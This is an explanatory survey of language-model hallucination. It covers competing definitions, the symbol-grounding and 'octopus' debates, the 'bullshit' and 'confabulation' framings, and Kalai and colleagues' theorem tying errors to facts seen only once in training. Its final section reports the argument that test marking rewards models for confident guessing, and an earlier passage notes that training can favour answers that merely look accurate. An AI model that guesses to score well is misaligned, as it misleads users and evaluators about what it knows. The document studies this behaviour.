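# Language-model outputs that contradict or go beyond their sources, and what they do to user trust

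## What it means for an output to contradict its source or lack support in it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use language models to summarise reports, translate letters, answer questions about a contract or write up web search results. In each of these tasks, the answer should follow an existing text, called the *source*. An output contains a *contradiction* if it is incompatible with the source, for example if a report states that sales fell and the summary states that they rose. An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the source neither states nor implies, though it may well be true. When a user asks a question without supplying a source, the model may answer with details that have no basis anywhere, such as a court case that never took place.

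Researchers call all of these *hallucinations*. Some writers would prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit", but "hallucination" is still the usual term. Its definition has changed several times since 2018, and recent papers use it in incompatible ways. As a result, someone who reads that a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers cannot tell what went wrong in those answers, or how far to trust the other 95%, without knowing what the researchers compared the answers with.

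### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Everything it can read when it answers (the instructions, the conversation so far, any source) is its *context*. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole response y to an input x as a product over its tokens:

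p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the input x and on the tokens before it, so an early error can lead to more errors later in the answer. The formula has no term for truth, and the source enters it only as part of x, where it makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, as any other text would.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, so that it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. They then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's preferences between responses. The knowledge that the weights retain is called the model's *parametric knowledge*, and it has gaps. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, note that models memorise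 rarely mentioned facts badly and lack events after the end of the training data. In their example of a rare fact, a model attributes the inherited disease phenylketonuria to a mutation in the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene.

Context and parametric knowledge both affect the probability of each word a model produces, and the finished text doesn't show which one a word came from. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a news item reports that a Dr. Kim has published a paper on quantum computing, and the model's summary begins with "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The item doesn't mention a nationality. Training text associates the surname with the country, and that association was enough to add "from South Korea" to a summary that otherwise follows its source.

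*Retrieval-augmented generation* is meant to give the context more influence on the answer. A search engine finds documents related to the question, and the software places them in the context before the model answers. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) describes these documents as what the model should use as ground truth, but they enter the same formula as any other text, and nothing in that formula guarantees that the model will follow them. In one of Brunello's examples, the retrieved page correctly gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft), but the model answers that the tower is 1,083 metres tall.

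### From stray translations to errors of fact

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of "hallucination" in artificial intelligence to computer vision, where it was close to praise and described methods that sharpen or complete an image by inventing plausible detail. In work on text, it meant a defect from early on. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and already cited damage to users' trust as a reason to worry.

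A bilingual reader can easily recognise a translation unrelated to its original, but a bad summary is harder to spot because it is often mostly right. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) therefore applied the definition to phrases rather than whole texts, calling a summary hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. They divided hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which misuse terms from the document, and *extrinsic* ones, which add material from outside it.

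The main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative candidacy for mayor of London. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not say he had held the office. Another system called the winner Nigel, which is extrinsic. A third added that the election would take place in 2016. This is also extrinsic because the article does not give the year, but it is correct, and the journalist who wrote the article's one-line summary added it too.

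Maynez and colleagues did not consider "2016" an error. They accepted additions that are true and improve the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. But few of the additions in their data were true. Three trained annotators judged each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary (500 articles, with summaries from four systems and a journalist), and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Those systems are now very old, so the percentage should not be applied to current ones, but the question of whether a true addition counts as an error remains open.

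Ji and colleagues' survey kept the two names but changed the definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that a reader can neither confirm nor refute from the source. For example, the source mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the summary adds that China has begun some. Some cases change category under these definitions. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was intrinsic when classified by origin, but it seems to become extrinsic here because the article does not clearly rule it out. The terms *contradiction* and *unsupported addition* follow Ji and colleagues' distinction.

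All of this assumes a source, which general-purpose chatbots often lack, and by 2023 researchers were using "hallucination" for any confident falsehood. Huang and colleagues therefore adapted the scheme to separate errors of *factuality*, where the output conflicts with real-world facts, from errors of *faithfulness*, where it departs from what the user supplied or contradicts itself.

Huang and colleagues count both plain falsehoods and uncheckable fabrications as factuality errors. An example of the first is the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, and an example of the second is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger". Their concept of faithfulness covers more than agreement with a source. A model is unfaithful if it departs from its source, for example by moving the origin of the Nile from the Great Lakes region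 to some mountain ranges. It is also unfaithful if it answers an English question that the user wanted translated into Spanish, or if it correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Ji and colleagues use faithfulness in a narrower sense, to mean only agreement with the source.

### Support and truth are separate questions

The difference between faithfulness and factuality is easiest to see when the source is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses a short document in which the most recent Summer Olympics took place on Mars in 2024. Four claims that a model might make after reading it cover the four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and true or false.

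| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the document** | There was a Summer Olympics in 2024. | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. |
| **Not supported by the document** | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris. | Cape Town has hosted the Summer Olympics. |

Contradictions and unsupported additions can each be true or false. The claim about Paris contradicts the document but is true, while a claim that the 2024 Games took place on Venus would contradict it and be false. The year "2016" in the London summary is an unsupported addition that is true, and the claim about Cape Town is one that is false.

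Nobody disputes that the Cape Town claim is an error. The Mars claim is faithful, so it gives a correct answer to a user who wants to know what the document contains, but not to one who wants to know about the Olympics. Most of the disagreement is over claims like the Paris one, which are true but unsupported. Maynez and colleagues would tolerate some of these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, would not, at least when the support is missing from the training data. They call a response made up of true statements without such support a "procedural hallucination", because a statement without a basis is correct only by coincidence and gives no ground for expecting the next one to be correct.

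Whether an output should add facts that its source doesn't contain also depends on the task. A summary of a witness statement is bad if it includes a fact the witness never mentioned, even if the fact is beyond doubt, because the reader will attribute it to the witness. In an answer to a child's question about the Olympics, a true fact from outside the source might be welcome.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) argue in *The Map of Misbelief* that the distinction between faithfulness and factuality is flawed because it treats any factually correct output as faithful, even one that contradicts the input. In their hypothetical example, the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. Such cases are real, but they don't undermine the distinction, because an output can be factually correct and still unfaithful. Huang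 and colleagues' category of "context inconsistency" includes outputs that depart from the context even when they are true.

A label such as "factual error" describes the result, but someone who wants to catch or prevent errors needs to know whether the model disregarded the text it was given or lacked the knowledge. Hajji and colleagues report that one popular kind of detector, which draws several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree, catches errors caused by missing knowledge but generally fails to catch departures from the input.

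### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

Bang and colleagues made the most consequential change to the vocabulary by proposing to separate hallucination from factuality entirely. They argue that facts about the world can be disputed and that a model should be judged only against the material it had access to, which is its context and training data. They therefore define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input context.

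This definition classifies some outputs in unfamiliar ways. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says in late 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, it is wrong but not hallucinating, because the answer matches everything in its training data. A description of the collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, counts as a hallucination.

Authors define "extrinsic" differently, so a reader has to check which sense each one uses. Ji and colleagues use it for content that is "not verifiable from the source", and Bang and colleagues for content that is "not consistent with the training data". Ji and colleagues give the Chinese vaccine trials in the COVID-19 summary as an example of an extrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues, and Agnimo and colleagues after them, count content as intrinsic if the input either contradicts it or does not support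 it, so they would classify the same addition as intrinsic.

This confusion already appears in published work. Hajji and colleagues credit the training-data sense to Ji and colleagues, but that survey defines the term against the source. The newer usage has not displaced the older ones either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still sorts hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says the schemes overlap because the field is still working out its categories.

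An advantage of the newer definition is that a model is judged only on what it could have got right and gets proper credit for *abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know. The definition is hard to apply in practice, because hardly anyone outside the developing company can search a model's training data. Brunello remarks that even the developers can find out what a model has learned from that data only by asking it questions and checking the answers. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, together with questions about entities they made up. Comparing output with an encyclopaedia is closer to an ordinary test of factuality than the definition suggests.

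### A definition that names its standard of comparison

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case on which competent people disagree. A model has the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" in its context. A user asks where Sherlock Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering would not, because it is true. They disagree because they are comparing the answer with different things, and the usual definitions of hallucination do not require them to specify which.

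Liu and colleagues' remedy is to make the comparison explicit. Their definition has four components:

- The *reference world model*, W, is whatever counts as reality for the task. Formally it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible. In practice it can be a document, a database, a chessboard or the real world.
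- The *view function*, V, gives the part of that world available to the model for a particular input x.
- The *conflict policy*, P, settles which information prevails when pieces of it disagree, for example that the document overrides general knowledge.
- The *truth function*, T, takes a claim c and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", given W and P.

To apply it, one breaks the output into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements a person can check separately. The output counts as hallucinated if and only if T returns "false" for at least one claim.

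The two Sherlock Holmes verdicts differ because the summarisation researcher takes the passage as the reference world and the other takes the real world. The definition also covers questions without any source. The view is then empty, but the reference world remains, so an output that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is false (Jon Fosse won it), even though nothing in the model's context could have corrected it.

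Liu and colleagues analyse an invented news item in which TechCorp reports third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, attributes the shortfall to supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the share price falls 8% in after-hours trading. In a model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised the company's strong performance despite supply chain challenges. The reference world is the article, which the model can see in full, and under the conflict policy outside knowledge may not override it.

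The first claim is that revenue was $2.1 billion. The article has the same figure, so the claim is true. The next is that TechCorp exceeded expectations. The article has it missing them, so the claim is false, and this alone settles the verdict on the whole summary. (It also shows how little a correct number guarantees, since the model has copied the figure faithfully and reversed its meaning.)

Liu and colleagues also mark as false the claim that Smith praised a strong performance, because she was explaining a shortfall. This is debatable, since chief executives routinely explain a bad quarter and praise the company in the same statement, and the article neither reports praise nor rules it out. On a stricter reading, the claim is an unsupported addition and should be marked "unknown".

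Liu and colleagues' stipulation that the article is a *complete* description of the events could justify the label, since praise that a complete article does not mention did not happen. But the same rule would make every unsupported addition to a summary false, so none could be labeled "unknown". Designers of a benchmark that adopts this definition would have to decide whether its sources count as complete, and the decision could change the results considerably. The summary's last phrase, about supply chain challenges, is supported by the article but missing from Liu and colleagues' list of claims. They acknowledge that test designers must choose how to divide an output into claims.

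The definition allows an answer to add claims that an incomplete source doesn't address. Liu and colleagues show this with a question about the capital of Freedonia, a country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The retrieved document describes the country as fictional and without a capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. The claims about Freedstadt are false, while the population claim is "unknown" because the document doesn't mention population. The answer fails because of the claims about Freedstadt, but an answer that gave only the population would pass.

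By contrast, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, treat all unverifiable content as hallucination. They want a clear standard, though they concede that it fits poorly with harmless cases such as a proposed idea for a research paper. Agnimo and colleagues use RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators have marked every span that conflicts with the supplied context or lacks support in it. One marked span makes the whole response count as hallucinated, even if what the span states is correct. If a model ended every summary with a plausible detail that nobody could check, that detail would make every summary count as hallucinated under the RAGTruth criterion, but none under Liu and colleagues' definition when the sources are not assumed to be complete.

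The definition also includes a distinction that its test cannot make. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate *internal* modelling of the world, and want to separate it from cases where a model has been rewarded for sounding sure and does so despite having better information. But the formal criterion applies only to the claims in the output, so a false claim fails it whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues also allow at one point that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by overstating what it can see. The distinction hardly matters to users, who see only the text, but it matters a lot to researchers trying to explain an error, who will need evidence beyond the output.

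The framework is still just as useful as a checklist, because it requires anyone who publishes a hallucination rate to state what the outputs were supposed to agree with. It does not settle whether the Sherlock Holmes answer is wrong, and Liu and colleagues accept that the choice of conflict policy can be subjective and that no complete reference world exists for open-ended questions.

### Trust, reliance, verification and calibration

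An error in an output does harm only through what somebody then believes or does. *Trust* is a user's belief that a system's outputs can be depended on, and *reliance* is acting on an output. Everyday language blurs the two, and they often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A clerk whose employer requires a summarising tool may rely on it all day without trusting it, and a person who thinks highly of a chatbot may never let it decide anything important. A questionnaire about confidence in AI therefore measures something different from an experiment that records whether people change their answers after reading a model's answer.

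*Overreliance* is acting on outputs that are wrong. The obvious protection is *verification*, which means checking an output against the source, or against the world, before acting on it. These two checks take different amounts of time and catch different errors. A reader who opens the article and finds that TechCorp missed its forecast has caught a contradiction in a minute. To catch an unsupported addition, the reader has to notice that the article doesn't contain the claim, which usually means reading all of it, and then the summary has saved no time. Comparing an output with its source can't catch an error in the source itself.

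A person or model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence are right. If a calibrated model conveyed its confidence, users could save their checking for the doubtful answers, and the model could abstain when its confidence was low. But Liu and colleagues point out that a model can report its uncertainty correctly and still fail at its task. For example, if a program that operates web pages for a user has a picture of the page that lacks the "Submit" button, it may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsubmitted.

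Whether a model's confidence is well calibrated also depends on the question. If a model answers that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, 99% confidence is justified as a matter of fact. But if the user asked what a document about Mars contained, that answer is wrong, and the high confidence makes the user less likely to check the document.

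## Arguments about whether text alone can tie a model to the world

A person can know that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics because she was there. A model trained only on text has nothing but other people's sentences about Paris, and some philosophers and linguists doubt that its own sentences are about the city at all. What they think it lacks is *grounding in the world*, a connection between a system's words and the things the words stand for. That lack might seem to explain why models make things up. (Developers also call an answer "grounded" when a retrieved document supports it, but that is a separate property, since the document is only more text.)

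### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, when many AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more characters to look up, so the search never arrives at a thing. The symbols mean something to people who read Chinese, but that meaning is, in a phrase of Harnad's that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Following the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the argument has these steps:

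1. A symbolic program has access only to symbols and to rules that operate on their shapes.
2. Relating symbols to other symbols never connects any of them to a thing in the world.
3. Without such a connection, a symbol has meaning only for an outside interpreter.
4. Therefore the program's symbols have no meaning of their own.

Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying symbols to representations that come from the senses, and he expected neural networks to help. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) argues that not every word needs its own tie, because a reader who can already identify what some words refer to can learn the others from definitions. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

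A language model is a neural network, but it receives no sensory input. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other tokens appear near it in the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *vector grounding problem* is Harnad's problem restated for these numbers, which seem no closer to the world than the words they came from. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still gives the pessimistic answer, presenting text as ungrounded in the same way as symbols.

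Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use *form* to mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define *meaning* as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.

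In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, knows no English but taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similarly worded messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and O has nothing useful to offer.

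1. Meaning relates forms to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict strings of text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

The story is meant to make the third premise plausible, and it relies on the prediction that O's replies will sooner or later go wrong. This prediction looked safe at the time. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, one of the large models of the day, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. It can still seem that O's messages mean nothing, but if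 O can answer everything A asks, there are no mistakes for its lack of grounding to explain.

The argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because those datasets specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also concede that a model trained on program code could learn some of what the code does from unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, if its developers equipped it to interpret them. The strict form of the argument therefore probably applies only to the first stage of a modern chatbot's training, in which it learns to predict web text.

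### How training might connect internal states to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to meet the problem head-on. They separate *referential* grounding, which links a representation to a thing, from four other relations that also go by the name of grounding. These link a representation to sensory representations, to other words, to what a conversation partner understands, or to a knowledge base. In each case the other end of the link needs grounding too. This counts against Harnad's own solution, because a stored image of a dog is one more representation, and somebody has to explain what makes it an image of a dog. (It also applies to retrieval, which falls under the knowledge-base relation.)

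*The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in its final form in 2026, bases its positive account on two conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through some causal chain, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, because it carries information about fire but was not selected to do so. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both, because they respond to edges and evolution selected them for doing so. They can therefore fail at their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge *misrepresents* the scene.

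In a blog post on the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a text-only model could meet the conditions. The model is causally connected to the world because it trains on what people write about what they perceive and do. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. Fine-tuning provides the selection. If developers reward factually accurate answers, the internal states that survive do so partly because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself, chiefly in domains with strict rules. For example, a model trained on the moves of a board game can come to encode the position on the board, and this encoding affects its predictions.

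The reward is the weak point for anyone interested in errors, because raters can reward only what looks accurate to them. Training may therefore also preserve states that help an answer look accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière need only some states to have the right history, so their thesis is compatible with a model that gets many facts wrong. The thesis also requires that the model be capable of error, since a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

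Most critics object to the thesis on other grounds. One reader commented on the blog post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it does not imply understanding. It would be useful for studying errors, because it would give a sense in which the model itself, and not only its reader, is wrong about Paris. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

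#### What text carries about space and colour

Experiments can test part of the dispute. The 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper reviews studies that looked for the structure of the world in models trained on text. In one, Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from models' internal representations. The predictions were better than chance for all the models, and better for larger models than for smaller ones.

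Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters and showed models a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" applied to them. The largest model, GPT-3, could handle related words that were not in the examples, as well as worlds that the researchers had rotated, while smaller models could not. When given colour words paired with their screen codes, such as "red" and [255, 0, 0], GPT-3 also produced good codes for colour terms outside the examples.

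These results are evidence against the strongest reading of the octopus argument, that text contains nothing about how the world is arranged. They do not show that text alone settles what words refer to. A map of relations among colours could also fit another set of things with the same relations, and Patel and Pavlick supplied examples that tied the map to actual colour codes. Performing better than chance also does not make a model reliable for users, since a model with a roughly correct internal map of Europe can still put a town in the wrong country.

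#### Images, bodies and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient to tie it to the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would have far richer data than text, but it would still be learning from recordings of other people's contact with the world. In their view, the tie depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour.

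By that standard, a language model that merely passes commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement. As a result, some of their internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that work. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from photographs or interaction, to the extent that such data reflect what speakers intend.

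Search tools can give a model facts that its training text did not contain, such as today's weather. Those facts help the user whether or not they make the model's word "rain" refer to rain.

### "Bullshit" and "confabulation"

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) ask what models' words are for, leaving aside whether they have meaning. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar misrepresents what he believes to be the facts, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They call bullshit *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead people about his aims, and *soft* if he doesn't.

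"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. The paper argues more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, treating its function of imitating a human speaker as something like an intention to pass for one.

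Hicks and colleagues think the choice of word has practical consequences. "Hallucination" suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, so better inputs would fix the problem. They point out that the same process produces both true and false sentences. In 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation", a psychological term for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. He liked its suggestion of creative gap-filling, though he granted that the metaphor is imperfect. Hicks and colleagues object that this term is also borrowed from human mental processes, and that it wrongly implies the model fills gaps only when the result is false.

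The term "bullshit" also has problems. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but answer that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertion. A pocket calculator also doesn't care whether 7 × 8 is 56, yet nobody calls its output bullshit. The obvious reply is that its makers designed it to be right. But then the argument depends on what the model was built to do rather than what it cares about, and the facts about what it was built to do are less clear than the dilemma requires. Hicks and colleagues describe training mainly as next-word prediction, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière describe chatbots whose developers also fine-tuned them for factual accuracy.

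The arguments in both papers rest on what training selected for. Hicks and colleagues hold that a selection process can give a program something like an aim, and they think training selected for sounding like a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it selected, at least in part, for being right. The answer depends on what developers rewarded and how the reward changed the model, so neither side can settle it by analysing the concept of bullshit.

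Liu and colleagues disagree more directly with Hicks and colleagues. They define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world, which presupposes that a model represents the world in some way, while Hicks and colleagues deny that models are designed to represent it at all. Hicks and colleagues also apply their label to everything a chatbot writes, including correct answers. The label is a reasonable warning against trusting a fluent answer just because the last one was right, but it doesn't help anyone work out which of two answers is wrong.

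### Which errors a lack of grounding could explain

A lack of grounding is neither sufficient nor necessary for a summary to contradict its source. The TechCorp summary said expectations were exceeded when the article said they were missed. Avoiding this error requires no contact with companies or share prices, because the word "missing" was in the context. A program that copied out the article's first sentence would have been faithful without any grounding. People with plenty of grounding also misreport documents they have just read.

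Text can teach a model that "missed" is incompatible with "exceeded", because that is a relation between words. This is a reply to the objection that summarising is harder than copying, and that a writer has to know what "missed expectations" means to rephrase it. Bender and Koller accept that if models trained only on form learned to translate accurately, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same would presumably hold for summaries. A more likely cause of confusing the two words is that opposites occur in very similar sentences, so a model that learns words from their surroundings may represent them as similar, though this is speculation until someone measures it.

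Grounding looks more relevant when a model answers without a source. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature is wrong about the world. But most people who know that Jon Fosse won learned it by reading, without ever meeting him. The model either lacked this information or failed to use it, and more text could have fixed either problem. Contact with the world matters most for facts that nobody has written down yet, such as whether a shop is open right now.

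The octopus argument applies equally to every model trained on text alone and to every sentence such a model produces. It therefore cannot explain why one model invents more court cases than another, or why the same model sometimes gets the Eiffel Tower's height right and sometimes gets it wrong. Those differences must be explained by something that varies, such as the training data, the reward, the question or the retrieved page, and finding out which one is responsible takes experiments.

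The conceptual arguments do establish that fluency is no evidence of contact with the world. Other claims in the same papers are empirical, even when argued from first principles. Hicks and colleagues, for example, maintain that connecting a chatbot to a database does little for its accuracy, because the model uses the data only to be more convincing. Their evidence was from 2023, when linking ChatGPT to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha brought moderate gains on simple problems. Measuring how much a source helps a newer model requires counting the model's errors with and without it.

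The octopus thought experiment may be most useful for what it shows about A, the islander who reads the octopus's messages. In Bender and Koller's account, A alone supplies the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!", because people who write English sentences usually mean something by them. They add that people readily attribute meaning to machines even when they know they are dealing with one. An investor who reads that TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" may likewise assume that whoever wrote it had looked at the figures. A thought experiment can't measure how many readers make that assumption about a summary they know a machine wrote, or how many then open the article.

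## Mathematical results on why models state falsehoods

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. To explain such answers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning to imitate text pushes a model towards falsehoods even if the text contains none. They also argue that the usual way of marking tests then rewards models for guessing. *Nature* later published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

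### Producing a text and judging one

Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid text with recognising one, and call the recognition task the *Is-It-Valid* problem. They prove that if a model's probabilities poorly separate valid texts from errors, the model must produce errors.

They start with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which belongs either to the valid texts V or to the errors E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors no probability at all. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

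err = p̂(E)

Now imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts from p and the other half are random picks from E. A simple rule turns any language model into a judge for this test: accept a text x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise reject it. The share of items that the rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

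The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the rule accepts. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of the training distribution, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the mistakes that the rule can make, one of which is to accept an error. The errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The rule accepts only texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces every accepted error at least twice as often as the test contains it.

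The rule may also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. If δ is close to zero, the model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. Little of this can go to valid texts, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% therefore goes to errors, again about twice the share of the test that the rule got wrong.

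The argument works only if δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues expect after the first, text-predicting stage of training. This stage lowers a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, and δ equals how steeply that loss changes as one scales the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together. If δ were large, training could still lower the loss by a little rescaling. Later stages train for other goals and can undo this calibration. The theorem is therefore about *base models*, which have been through the first stage only, and may not apply to a finished chatbot, which can be miscalibrated in this sense.

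### Facts that the training text mentions once

To get a number out of the inequality, one needs to know how large err_iiv is. It is low for spelling, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model them as *arbitrary facts*: every prompt c has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" is also valid. A prompt is a *singleton* if the training data answer it exactly once. If S is the set of singletons and N the number of training examples, the *singleton rate* is sr = |S|/N. With a probability of at least 99%,

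err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for a birthday.

Although the model could have memorised the facts it saw only once (singletons), the bound depends on them because they provide an estimate of what it has never seen. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collector's net are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, singletons indicate how often a question will concern somebody who is missing from the training text. For such a person, 364 of the 365 birthdays the model could give are wrong.

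Suppose, then, that a training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays and that 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, and the headline result is that a base model gives a false date for at least about 20% of birthday questions. This requires several assumptions:

- The questions follow the same distribution as the training data, so that the model meets famous and obscure people in the same proportions.
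- The training data contain no false dates, and there is only one way of writing each date.
- Nothing else in the data gives a clue to anybody's birthday.
- The model is calibrated, with δ near zero.

Even then, 1,000 mentions are far too few for the theorem to guarantee any errors, because its third term comes to about 2.4 and makes the lower bound negative. If the share of singletons stays at 20% but the number of mentions rises to 100 million, the third term subtracts only about 1.5 percentage points. The term for wrong dates subtracts another 0.5, so the model must err on at least 18% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of about sr, the share of singletons, so the bound can't be much higher.

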